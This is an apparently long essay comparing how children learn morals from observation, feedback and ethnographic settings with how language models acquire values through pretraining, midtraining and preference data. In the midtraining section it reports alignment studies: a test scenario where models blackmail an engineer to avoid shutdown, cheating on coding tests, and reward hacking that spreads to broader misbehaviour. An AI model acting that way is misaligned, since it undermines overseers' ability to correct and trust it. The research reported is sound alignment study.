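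Many of the recordings are old. Nencheva and colleagues used English transcripts of 587 toddlers from North America and Britain, with known recording dates from 1962 to 2009, and had no information on the children's ethnicity. Ramezani and colleagues could check race and class in only one collection, of four-year-olds in black and white, working-class and upper-class American families. Care and harm came up most in every group, followed by fairness, although the children in white families talked more about harm.

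All of this speech is in English, and the ranking of concerns may not hold elsewhere. According to *Cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences*, the proportion of speech addressed to the child before age three differed almost tenfold between Chicago and a Yucatec Mayan community in Mexico. An estimate of 30 to 60 moral sentences a day, based on what American mothers said to their toddlers, can't be applied where adults seldom speak to toddlers directly.

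Even in Chicago, the estimate leaves out what a child overhears. When Sam's parents argue at dinner about whether a neighbour cheated them over a fence, they use plenty of moral words but address none of them to Sam.

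## Learning right and wrong by watching others

Sam may learn something about cheating by listening to his parents argue about the fence, even though nobody is talking to him or correcting him. Psychologists call this observational learning.

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, divided learning by watching others into four steps: attention, retention, reproduction and motivation. Leo, for example, stood in the doorway while Sam hit the baby and their mother scolded Sam. Leo has to pay attention, and he would miss the scene if he were watching television. He has to retain it, as a picture or in words such as "Sam hit her and Mum got cross", or he can't use it the next day. He has to be able to reproduce what he saw. A five-year-old can hit a baby or rub her arm, but he can't yet talk two neighbours out of a quarrel, however often he sees his father do it. Finally, he needs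 a motive to act on what he has learned.

Seeing other people rewarded or punished can motivate a child to copy or avoid what they did, an effect Bandura called vicarious reinforcement. When Sam was scolded for hitting, hitting probably looked less attractive to Leo too.

In an experiment Bandura published in 1965, young children watched a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. In one version a second adult rewarded the attacker, in another the second adult punished him, and in a third nothing followed. Children who had seen the punishment copied fewer of the attacks. Then the experimenter offered all the children treats for showing what the adult had done, and the difference disappeared. The children who had seen the punishment had learned the attacks as well as the others had.

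Counting only the acts that children copy therefore underestimates how much they learn by watching. The experiment also points to a weakness in vicarious punishment. Like the direct punishment that Hoffman distrusts, it may teach Leo only to avoid hitting when his mother is there.

### Showing generosity and preaching it

If children learn by watching, what a parent does may matter more than what the parent recommends. The psychologist J. Philippe Rushton tested this in 1975 with 140 children aged 7 to 11. According to Florida Tech's *Children & Generosity*, he compared the effects of seeing an adult share and hearing an adult preach about sharing. Seeing someone share made the children more generous, both immediately and weeks later (six weeks according to Florida Tech, eight according to the abstract of Rushton's paper). Preaching worked less well.

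The second test is more informative. A child who gives money right after seeing an adult give may only be doing what seems expected in that room. That explanation is weaker if the child still gives weeks later, although the second test may have reminded the children of the first.

Preaching can help, though. In another set of experiments, children anonymously gave away more of their earnings after an adult appealed to their empathy. This fits Hoffman's view that discipline works best when it draws attention to how someone else feels.

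### A rule from a single act

The children in Rushton's study saw an adult do something most people already consider good. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, tested whether three-year-olds would treat an act as a rule when there was no rule to learn.

The researchers tested 48 children in daycare centres in a German city. Each child first played with a polar-bear puppet called Max, who made mistakes such as putting a disk on a peg the wrong way round, so the child knew correcting him was fine. Max then went to sleep. An adult took an unfamiliar object and a tool out of a bag, laughed in surprise, and did something pointless with them, such as pushing the object forward with a flat piece of wood. Nobody said this was the right way to do it. Max woke up and moved the object in a different way, with the same result, and the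 researchers recorded whether the child objected. Each child did this four times with different objects.

The children were in three groups of 16. In one, the adult caught the child's eye, said "Look!" and acted deliberately. In another, a stranger at a separate table acted deliberately but paid the child no attention. In the last, the stranger did the same thing by accident and said "Oops!"

In a second experiment with 48 other children, the adult made a rule even less plausible by pulling junk out of a rubbish bag, including a damaged snail shell and a crumpled sandwich paper. The table shows the average number of rounds, out of four, in which a child objected to what Max did.

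| What the child saw | Objects from the adult's own bag | Junk from a rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| Adult shows the child a deliberate act | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Stranger acts deliberately, ignoring the child | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Stranger does it by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In both experiments, children objected more after a deliberate act than after an accident, and whether the adult had been showing them the act made no reliable difference. If the warm-up had simply taught them to correct a clumsy puppet, they would have objected equally in all three groups. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello had already reached a similar conclusion in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (2011).

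However, the children objected to a stranger's deliberate act in only 28 percent of rounds in the first experiment and 20 percent in the second, compared with 9 and 5 percent after an accident. Some may have been too shy to object, as Schmidt and colleagues suggest. The measure was also generous, because it counted remarks such as "You can slide it like this!", which might be a friendly tip rather than a claim that Max was wrong.

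The bigger problem for the sparse-signal premise is that the rules weren't moral. Nobody is hurt if a bear pushes a snail shell the wrong way, so at most the children had inferred a convention. Schmidt and colleagues also think children infer a rule from a deliberate act only when it has no obvious purpose, so that doing it that way seems to be the point. Acts that wrong other people usually have an obvious purpose. A boy who takes another child's truck wants the truck, and a child watching him has no need to suppose he is following a rule.

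### How watching changes the count

Even with these limits, a child can learn a norm from a single observation, without feedback, so children can learn more norms than they receive corrections for.

Nucci and Turiel recorded about four moral transgressions an hour at each of the preschools they visited. Suppose a preschool has 20 children. On average, each child commits one of the recorded transgressions every five hours, and could get moral feedback on it. Each child could also witness the 3.8 an hour that the other children commit, 19 times as many as the child commits. This is an upper limit, since a child won't see every transgression. The count also leaves out good behavior, such as taking turns and comforting others, which children see even when no one comments on it.

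Because children learn this quickly, they also infer rules that don't exist. If Leo's grandfather always pours the milk before the tea, Leo may tell a visitor that she is doing it wrong. That is harmless, but he might also notice that only his mother cooks and conclude that men aren't allowed to. He can't tell that these are habits rather than rules until he sees someone break the pattern without anyone minding, or someone tells him.

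A few words can help a child tell rules from habits. Li (2022), in *The Development of Language and Morality as Forms of Social Action*, had children aged three and a half help set up a tea party with a woman or a six-year-old girl. They copied her choices more when she presented them as a norm ("we always use this kind of plate") than when she presented them as her preference that day. In another experiment, children aged four to five and a half decided how to divide things between people while talking to a puppet. They were more likely to be fair if the puppet disagreed with them or asked them to justify themselves, so feedback added something that watching alone had not.

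### How far pretraining resembles watching

Almost none of the text that a language model learns to predict in pretraining has a label saying whether the conduct in it was right or wrong. Similarly, a child sees a great deal of behavior in the family with little commentary, and much of this watching happens before or alongside correction. A model that has read thousands of stories about betrayal can predict how people will react to it before receiving any preference comparisons. Later training might then need only to draw on what the model has already learned, much as a mother who says "That hurt her" relies on her child already knowing what "hurt" means.

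The likeness is weaker in three ways. Sam sees how people react to an act, he usually sees it within seconds, and he knows the people involved. Text describes reactions too, but a novelist can describe the consequences two hundred pages later or leave them out.

Sam also has his own needs. He wants the cup, so he has to give something up when he learns not to take it, and Bandura's motivation step covers whether he is willing to. Pretraining has no clear counterpart to this step, since it rewards a model equally for predicting what a thief says and what the victim says. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a pretrained model as able to simulate many personas with different values, from which later training assembles an assistant. Sam also sees many kinds of people, but he doesn't have to learn to speak as each of them.

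Finally, a child hears far fewer words than a language model is trained on. At 2,000 remarks a day (the higher estimate of how much a mother says to a toddler) and five words a remark, a child would hear about 18 million words by age five. Minder and colleagues trained their largest models, which are small by industry standards, on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 20,000 times as many words. The comparison leaves out everything the child sees, which is most of what observational learning depends on.

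### Whether exposure changes what AI models do

Researchers can vary the stories a language model reads, an experiment they can't run by raising children on different stories. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on the same ordinary text. For one model, they added AI-written documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI system faces a temptation and acts well. They then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios.

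The ordinary model chose the bad action 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model that had read extra documents about well-behaved AI systems. Tice and colleagues had written the documents around those same scenarios, so this was partly a test of what the model had read. But the rate also fell, from 40 to 6 percent, on 1,503 questions for which they had written no documents. Reading about badly behaved AI systems had less effect, raising the rate from 45 to 51 percent on the first set of questions and making no difference on the second.

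The advantage lasted through fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on 270,000 pairs of responses. When the models were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34 percent of the time and the other model 9 percent.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI reused these documents on a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. Midtraining is extra training between pretraining and the later stages. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems, another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning problems.

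On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked as Tice and colleagues would predict, but with smaller gaps. In seven chat tests, the two copies that had read documents mostly scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. On one of these tests, the copy that had read about bad behavior did better than the one that had read about good behavior. In the agentic tests, where a model carries out a task in several steps, the three copies did not differ significantly on average. Some of these tests were coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI suggests that reading about any kind of misbehavior may make misbehavior more salient to a model, so that later training improves its conduct faster.

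Two months later, Anthropic reported a more encouraging result in *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow and on stories about admirable AI characters. In a fictional scenario where a model could blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate run, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

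| | What the model read | What training followed | Where it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Scenarios in which an AI system chooses the good action | Fine-tuning and preference training | Two-choice questions |
| OpenAI | The same kind of scenarios | Reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training | Two-choice questions, less strongly |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Written principles, and stories that give a character's reasons | Reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behavior | Blackmail and similar tests |

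The type of training that followed may explain the difference. Anthropic's reinforcement learning pushed the model in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's was unrelated to them. The content of the documents may matter too. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the gap, because OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, while Kutasov and colleagues saw a clear improvement from only 14 million tokens of stories.

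The two companies' results also conflict less than they seem to. In OpenAI's version of the same blackmail test, both copies that had read documents did substantially better than the one that hadn't, and the copy that had read about good behavior did best. Still, nobody has changed these differences one at a time, so we can only guess which matters most. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), the evidence is mixed on whether such effects survive later training.

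Kutasov and colleagues also found that examples of good conduct teach much more when they include reasons. They trained a model on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI system turned down a chance to misbehave, and its rate of misbehavior in tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the replies in the training data also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The model was learning to produce these replies itself, so this is closer to a child practising than watching, but the result fits the earlier point that Sam learns more from a reason than from a bare "No!"

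Minder and colleagues put the reasons into pretraining. They inserted short first-person reflections, based on a set of written principles, into about 10 percent of the documents, as a parent might comment on a story while reading it aloud. A model that saw the reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model, but one that saw them only at the end did no better than the ordinary model. The benefit depended on later training in the same voice, and they did not test whether it lasts through reinforcement learning.

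Researchers disagree about timing. Tice and colleagues found that documents added at the very end worked almost as well as documents added throughout, with bad-choice rates of 15.2 and 13.2 percent respectively. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, often got the most robust models by starting the interventions 20 to 60 percent of the way through pretraining.

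Even a strong effect can wear off. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on about 3,000 documents that linked AI systems with compassion for animals. It scored 77 percent on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers, though it had trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The first model's advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

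A model can also learn to talk about conduct one way and behave another. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave models documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Earlier work had shown that models that learn to do this can start misbehaving in unrelated ways, and Jose and Stastny hoped the documents would prevent that. The models did describe reward hacking favorably, but they still misbehaved broadly after learning to do it. The documents could add new associations but were poor at overriding ones the models already had.

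The fading is a poor guide to what children retain, because in these experiments training on the documents usually ends before the later training starts. Minder and colleagues tested something closer to a child's situation. They trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, which weakened the models' values, and then repeated the training with 3,000 of the earlier safety conversations mixed in. This restored most of what the models had lost. Children get similar reminders every day, because they keep watching their families while they learn everything else.

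## Societies that give children little moral instruction

Children who watch their families all day might learn the family's values even if nobody tries to teach them. Anthropologists can check this in societies where adults rarely instruct children. If children there grow up to hold the values of the people around them, children don't need instruction to learn values.

The test depends on adults rarely instructing children and on the children acquiring the values anyway. Even if both are true, instruction might still help children learn faster, and children might still need feedback. An aunt who grunts and pushes a toddler's hand away from another child's food hasn't explained anything, but she has given him moral feedback. A society without moral lessons therefore supports the sparse-signal premise only if this kind of feedback is also rare.

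### Lancy's claim and his critics

The anthropologist David Lancy argues in *Teaching: Natural or Cultural?* that teaching has been very rare across cultures and through history, and that societies can pass on their culture without it. He reached this conclusion in four reviews of the anthropological literature, the latest of which also covers historical records. He describes children who learn by watching, imitating, playing and helping, mostly on their own initiative. Parents in some societies think teaching harms children.

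Lancy also thinks Western middle-class parents teach children many things that children elsewhere pick up for themselves, such as how to speak, pretend and play with toys. So a parent teaching something doesn't show that the child needed the lesson. The toddlers in Dahl's study might likewise have worked out some of their mothers' moral reasons on their own.

Some of Lancy's own evidence suggests that children can get plenty of feedback with little instruction. He cites Robert LeVine's work on the Gusii, a farming people in East Africa, whose mothers rarely speak to their infants and later address their children with commands and threats rather than praise or questions. A Gusii boy who hits his sister might hear a threat every time, so he could get as much moral feedback as Sam even though he would be given few reasons.

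Boyette and Hewlett point out that much of the argument between Lancy and his critics is about what "teaching" means. Hewlett and Roulette (2016), in *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, say that Lancy means the kind of instruction Western schools provide. They define teaching as changing one's behavior to help another person learn, so pointing at a ripe yam can qualify. Even some of Lancy's critics agree that small-scale societies lack teaching under his stricter definition.

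Scalise Sugiyama (2022), in *Learning What to Learn*, accepts that forager children learn a lot by observation and imitation, but argues that this doesn't mean adults rarely teach them. She quotes Charles Eastman, a Dakota writer who in 1902 rejected the common belief that Native Americans had no systematic education for their children.

### Ten Aka infants

Hewlett and Roulette looked for their broader kind of teaching among the Aka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa who live in camps of 25 to 35 people. The Aka value autonomy so highly that, by custom, they don't tell others, including children, what to do, so if adults anywhere leave children to learn by themselves, we would expect the Aka to.

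The researchers filmed ten infants aged 12 to 14 months for about an hour each, in or near their camps. They counted 112 teaching episodes, or 11.2 an hour. Nearly half lasted less than three seconds. An episode could include several kinds of teaching. The table shows how often each main kind occurred and who did the teaching.

| Kind of teaching | Mother | Father | Other adults | Other children | Total |
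|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing attention to a skill or a piece of knowledge | 29 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 41 |
| Demonstrating a task | 22 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| Showing disapproval | 9 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 27 |
| Moving the infant to another place or activity | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| Showing approval | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Explaining in words | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Disapproval meant a displeased comment or sound, or moving the infant's body, when the infant hit or threatened somebody or began to do something dangerous. Another thing infants did wrong was take too much food, which matters in a society where people share food with the whole camp every day.

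About half of the disapprovals (13 of 27) occurred without any other kind of teaching, generally after the infant had hit or pushed someone. That is about 1.3 an hour, roughly twice the rate at which the mothers in Dahl's study stepped in over harm. But Dahl counted only mothers, and Aka mothers gave only a third of the disapprovals (9 of 27, or 0.9 an hour). If half of those were about hitting, Aka mothers corrected harm slightly less often than the American mothers did.

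These rates come from ten hours of film and varied a lot between infants. Four of the ten infants received no disapproval on film. Hewlett and Roulette filmed mostly in the morning and late afternoon, when people sit around the camp and have more time for infants, so the average over a whole day may be lower. They wanted to film more infants, but a civil war in the Central African Republic prevented it.

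The Aka gave infants hardly any reasons, and their six verbal explanations were about digging for roots and building fires. An infant who hit someone usually got only scalar feedback, such as an irritated noise. At 13 months, the infant would have understood little of an explanation anyway.

Lancy could reasonably argue that some of these noises aren't teaching. Hewlett and Roulette don't count an action as teaching if it is only a by-product of another activity, such as shouting "snake!" to warn the camp. A man who grunts when an infant hits him may just be annoyed. The researchers required the adult to attend to the infant and the infant to respond, but this doesn't show that the man wanted the infant to learn anything. His motive doesn't matter for a count of moral feedback, though, because the infant hears the same grunt either way.

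### How much people talk to Tsimane children

*Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population* (Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues, 2019) measured how often people speak to children among the Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in lowland Bolivia. Observers visited groups of neighbouring households in six villages for two or three hours at a time. Every half hour, they wrote down what each person was doing at that moment.

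For babies under a year old, someone was talking to the baby in 18 of 1,546 observations. In minutes per daylight hour, that is

$$\frac{18}{1546}\times 60 \approx 0.7$$

On the same visits, people spent about four minutes an hour talking to each of the others present. They talked to each child for under one minute an hour until age 4, about two minutes between ages 4 and 8, and about four minutes between 8 and 11.

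A Tsimane baby might hear roughly five remarks a day that contain a moral word, compared with 30 to 60 for an American toddler. This estimate assumes that people make 20 remarks a minute when they talk to a baby, so 0.7 minutes of talk an hour comes to about 170 remarks in a twelve-hour day. It also assumes that 3.1 percent of those remarks contain a moral word, as in the English transcripts that Ramezani and colleagues searched. Nobody has measured the Tsimane share, and it could be much higher if parents talk to babies mainly to forbid things.

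Children can receive frequent feedback even if adults rarely speak to them. If Tsimane adults showed disapproval as often as the Aka did (2.7 times an hour) and spent three seconds on it each time, they would use only 8 of the 42 seconds an hour they spend talking to a baby. Wordless disapproval wouldn't take any of that time. The half-hourly observations couldn't measure something so brief, because at that rate only three or four of the 1,546 would have coincided with a disapproval, even if the observer recognised every one.

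Cristia and colleagues also counted only speech to one person at a time, so a mother's shout of "stop fighting" at three children would count as undirected speech. A Tsimane child hears plenty of speech that isn't meant for her alone. Medical Xpress' *Researchers study the universality of language acquisition in children* (2017) reports that a child has about eight people around her at any moment and hears conversations for around ten minutes an hour. If those conversations include gossip about a lazy cousin, the child learns what people think of laziness.

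Not all small-scale societies are this quiet around infants. Cristia and colleagues cite studies from the 1970s in which observers noted whether a caregiver vocalized during each five-second interval. Caregivers among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, vocalized in 10 percent of intervals, compared with 7 percent for working-class mothers in Boston and 15 percent for middle-class ones. Elsewhere, speech directed at children becomes common later. In one study of Mayan children in Mexico, only 20 percent of the utterances they heard at 13 months were directed at them. By 33 months the share was 60 percent, almost the same as for children of about that age in Chicago.

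### Sharing, teasing and ostracism

When adults don't explain the rules, children may learn some of them from other people's reactions and from taking part in daily work. Lew-Levy, Lavi and colleagues (2017), in *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Social and Gender Norms?*, reviewed 77 publications on forager children. They found that adults rarely punish children, but both adults and other children respond to them in many other ways.

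Sharing gets the most active teaching. San infants (the !Kung are one San people) begin to hand objects to others at about eight months, and their parents encourage them aloud. !Kung parents and grandparents enter a baby into a system of gift exchange within the first six months and continue the exchanges in the child's name until the child takes over, between ages 5 and 9. The parents' spoken encouragement doesn't fit well with the synopsis of Lancy's later book *Learning Without Lessons*, which lists praise among the practices that are rare or absent in small-scale societies.

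Children also learn to share by doing it alongside adults. Batek children in Malaysia and Hadza children in Tanzania help hand out food to the rest of the camp. A Batek girl who carries a portion to each family practises sharing each time, and a family that gets nothing can complain to her. Hadza children start foraging and sharing what they find at about three. Although the Aka respect autonomy, older Aka children received more commands to share than younger ones did.

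Adults react more mildly to aggression. When infants hit, adults in several societies separate and distract them. Batek parents believe it is wrong to force a child to obey, so they tease and laugh at an older child who behaves aggressively. Other children can be harsher. Among the Mbuti of central Africa, older children may ostracize a child who starts a quarrel, and among the San they may punish the attacker.

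A laugh is harder to interpret than a "no". Sam might think people are laughing because hitting is funny, and do it again. He would have to tell mockery from amusement, which may be harder for a toddler than for a five-year-old. Ostracism is easier to understand because the child who hit loses his playmates, but he may not know why they left unless somebody tells him.

In several societies, adults also threaten children with a creature that comes for those who misbehave. Hoffman would probably class this as power assertion, but if the child believes the creature can see him, it may work better than a threat of parental punishment when no adult is around.

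### Inuit morality plays

The anthropologist Jean Briggs studied Inuit families in the Canadian Arctic. As Lew-Levy and colleagues summarize her work, adults playfully ask a child a question that the child finds personally threatening, then act out the consequences of different answers. Briggs called this a morality play. One of her essays takes its title from such a question, "Why don't you kill your baby brother?"

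Suppose an aunt asked Sam, with a smile, why he doesn't hit his baby sister with the spoon. If he said he would, she might pretend to cry over the baby. If he said he wouldn't, she might ask whether he loves her even when she takes his cup. Sam would have to think about hitting the baby at a time when he wasn't angry with her, which Hoffman would probably count as an advantage. But Sam may not be sure his aunt is joking, and fear could make it harder for him to think about the question.

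The play gives Sam feedback on something he hasn't done. An observer would count no reactions to misbehavior, because Sam didn't misbehave, and might count no explanations, because his aunt never stated a rule. Yet Sam might remember the scene longer than he remembers ten ordinary corrections. Nobody has counted how often these plays happen, so we can't say how much of an Inuit child's moral learning they account for.

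Inuit adults may not consider the morality plays to be teaching. According to Briggs, they believe there is no point in instructing a child before he has some *ihuma* (sense or reason), which appears at around five or six. But her book about the plays is about a three-year-old. A visitor who asked Inuit parents whether they taught young children right from wrong might have been told that they didn't.

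Children in other societies give each other similar lessons without adults. Mbuti children re-enact quarrels they have seen adults have and try to settle them better than the adults did. Older Yup'ik girls in Alaska use a special knife to draw stories in snow or earth for younger girls. The stories convey the community's values and the roles of men and women.

### What the evidence can't settle

There is fairly good evidence that children can learn their group's values without much explanation from adults, but little evidence that they can do so without many reactions to what they do. Most anthropologists describe these reactions without counting them. Only 23 of the 77 publications that Lew-Levy and colleagues reviewed contain any quantitative data, and only one is an experiment. Nearly half are about three peoples, the Aka, the Inuit and the San. A companion review, *How Do Hunter-Gatherer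 Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, also found that the San and the Aka had received the most consistent attention.

Observers also tend to record what strikes them. Lew-Levy and colleagues cite a study by Garfield and others of a large archive of ethnographic reports, in which teaching accounted for 58.3 percent of the recorded instances of learning about values and kinship, and imitation for none. Garfield and colleagues suggest that ethnographers write down teaching more often than they write down a child quietly watching. Lancy read many of the same kinds of report with a narrower definition of teaching and found hardly any.

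Subtle reactions are also easy to miss. Hewlett and Roulette could replay a three-second frown on film, but an ethnographer taking notes may never see it. Access to families matters too. A contributor to Cognition and Culture's *What's the point of talking to your child?* notes that LeVine and his colleagues, using observations by local women, found that mothers and other caregivers did talk to babies. The contributor suggests that male ethnographers who had little contact with women and children might have reported that mothers almost never talked to babies.

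Lew-Levy and colleagues propose that holding back can be a form of teaching. Nayaka adults in India know what their children are doing and deliberately don't interfere, because they think children need to learn by themselves. This may well teach children to be independent. But by this definition, an American mother who sees a shove and decides to let the children sort it out is also teaching, and it becomes almost impossible to find a society without teaching.

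Researchers seldom measure whether children have acquired the values either. They see that adults share food and rarely fight, and infer that the children must have learned to do the same. There is some direct evidence that children learn to share, since Hadza children share more as they get older. The evidence on aggression is less clear. Children in peaceful groups tend to be less aggressive than children in groups that go to war, but San children still sometimes fight.

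The result may also not carry over to larger societies. The anthropologist Margaret Mead thought that children in small societies learned easily partly because everyone agreed on what was important to learn. An Aka child who sees the whole camp share food gets the same lesson from everybody. Leo's classmates come from 25 families that may disagree about whether you have to share your lunch. Watching others could be enough to teach the Aka child but leave Leo confused, and he may need somebody to tell him which rule applies at school.

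Lew-Levy and colleagues describe one group that changed how much it instructed its children. As San families settled in villages, adults gave girls more chores and called on them more often, and differences between girls' and boys' behavior became more like those in farming societies. This could mean that instruction changes what children learn. But a girl who stays near the house to mind a baby also spends more of the day watching women work, so both her instruction and her exposure increase.

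## A childhood's total feedback and the size of AI preference datasets

The studies so far give hourly rates for parents, teachers, siblings and playmates, mostly from American and British homes and schools. Multiplying each rate by the hours a child spends with those people gives a rough total for a childhood:

$$N=\sum_{s}\sum_{a} r_{s,a}\times h_{s,a}\times d_{a}$$

Here $r_{s,a}$ is the number of pieces of feedback per hour that a child gets from source $s$ (such as parents) in age band $a$, $h_{s,a}$ is the number of waking hours per day the child spends with that source, and $d_a$ is the number of days in the band.

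At the rate Dahl measured, 10.3 interventions an hour, a mother who spends ten waking hours a day with her toddler would correct him about 37,600 times a year. About 2,400 of those would concern harm to others. The ten hours is a guess, and Dahl's families weren't typical, since 77 percent of the caregivers had a college degree.

### Ten years of moral feedback

The estimate below covers the years from a child's first birthday to the eleventh. None of the studies measured how long children spend with each source of feedback, so the hours are guesses about a child who starts preschool at three. The hours for different sources overlap, because a child can play with a sibling while a parent is in the room.

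For feedback from parents, the middle case uses Dahl's 0.67 harm corrections an hour until the third birthday and half that afterwards, on the guess that older children hit less but do other things wrong. The low case uses the evening reports that Essler and Paulus collected, which came to one transgression every eight hours. The high case uses one correction an hour at every age, which is roughly Dahl's rate if the property conflicts he left out are included.

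For feedback from other children, the high rate is the earlier estimate of 1.9 objections an hour between siblings aged 2 to 4. The middle rate applies the same assumptions to the less frequent quarrels that Kramer and colleagues recorded. The low rate is the estimate for Nucci and Turiel's preschools, which again assumes groups of 20.

The rates for teachers are the earlier estimates, which depend on a guess about what share of their remarks are moral. A school year of 1,000 hours averages 2.7 hours a day over all 365 days.

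| Source | Hours a day, ages 1–2 | Ages 3–5 | Ages 6–10 | Low rate per hour | Middle rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 10 | 7 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.67, then 0.33 from age 3 | 1.0 |
| Other children | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Teachers | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The next table multiplies these out. It gives figures to the nearest ten only so that the columns add up.

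| Age and source | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 1–2, parents | 910 | 4,870 | 7,300 |
| Ages 1–2, other children | 290 | 1,170 | 2,770 |
| Ages 3–5, parents | 960 | 2,550 | 7,670 |
| Ages 3–5, other children | 660 | 2,630 | 6,240 |
| Ages 3–5, teachers | 60 | 300 | 510 |
| Ages 6–10, parents | 910 | 2,430 | 7,300 |
| Ages 6–10, other children | 1,100 | 4,380 | 10,400 |
| Ages 6–10, teachers | 100 | 500 | 850 |
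| Total moral feedback | 4,990 | 18,830 | 43,040 |
| Sentences of moral talk (not in the total) | 113,000 | 223,000 | 1.7 million |

In the middle case, a child gets about 19,000 pieces of moral feedback in ten years, or about five a day. About 11,500 of them come before the sixth birthday. That is the better figure to compare with Pope and Belrose's claim that children learn a society's values "within a few years". From age three on, other children provide more of the feedback than parents do.

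The row for moral talk is based on a child hearing 31, 61 or 457 moral sentences a day, the range found earlier for American families. The total excludes this row because most of these sentences are about someone else's conduct and some are parental corrections that are already counted.

The total leaves out parents' praise for good conduct and everything a child learns by watching. It counts some episodes twice, as when Ada screams and a parent then steps in. It also describes a child in the kind of family that psychologists have studied most. No hourly rates exist for Aka or Tsimane children past infancy.

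### Which assumptions matter most

Another assumption affects the total more than applying a toddler's rate to a ten-year-old, although that step looks the boldest. The table shows how the middle case changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

| Change to the middle case | Ten-year total |
|---|---|
| None | 18,800 |
| Parents correct at the toddler rate at every age | 23,800 |
| Parents correct at the rate in mothers' evening reports | 11,800 |
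| Parents' corrections include property conflicts | 23,800 |
| Other children object 0.2 times an hour | 12,700 |
| Other children object 1.9 times an hour | 30,100 |
| Every correction by a parent and every remark by a teacher counts, moral or not | 168,000 |
| Only parents' reasons that mention harm to someone count | 2,500 |

If parents kept giving feedback at the toddler rate through the school years, the total would rise by about a quarter, because a school-age child in this estimate spends only four hours a day with them. The rate of feedback from other children affects the total more, and the evidence for it is weaker. An only child who sees few playmates would be near the bottom of the range, whatever the parents do.

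The definition of "moral" matters far more than either. If corrections about mess and danger and teachers' remarks about schoolwork count, the total is about nine times as large. If only the clearest inductions count, such as "That'll hurt your sister", it falls to about 2,500, or two every three days. Two people who agreed about every event in a childhood could therefore give totals that differ by a factor of more than 60.

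Children have one discipline encounter every 6 to 9 minutes between the ages of two and ten, according to a figure that probably comes from Hoffman. As a rough check, that rate gives 114,000 to 172,000 encounters over the hours assumed here, which agrees fairly well with the middle case of about 107,000 parental corrections of all kinds for the same ages. However, nobody seems to have measured the rate directly in children of eight or nine.

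### Preference datasets in 2022 and 2023

Early preference datasets are the easiest to compare with a childhood's feedback, because people made nearly all the judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes one that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings.

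A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. The whole set therefore held roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. Not all of these were separate judgments, because a contractor who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled the comparisons together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they had to treat all the comparisons from one prompt as a unit.

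During training, OpenAI also put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful, so the contractors weren't mainly judging right and wrong. It had earlier asked them to rate whether an output was "potentially harmful", but stopped because they had to speculate too much about how someone would use it.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports separate datasets of about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness set, they tried to lead the model into saying something harmful and picked the *more* harmful reply. When Anthropic first reviewed its workers, about 20 people had supplied some 80 percent of the data. A child's situation is somewhat similar, since most of the feedback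 comes from one household and one classroom.

Meta's dataset was much larger. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, which Meta collected in 14 weekly batches that grew from 5,561 to 249,356. Meta collected them weekly because a reward model becomes less accurate when the chat model starts to produce new kinds of response. The annotators were therefore judging the model's current behavior, much as parents react to what a child does now. As the model improved, the annotators more often found it hard to tell which of two responses was better.

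Most of the 1.4 million comparisons were about helpfulness. In an experiment on how much safety data the model needed, Meta used about 900,000 helpfulness samples and up to 100,000 safety samples. The safety score rose substantially as Meta added safety data, and the helpfulness score stayed level.

### Labels written by models

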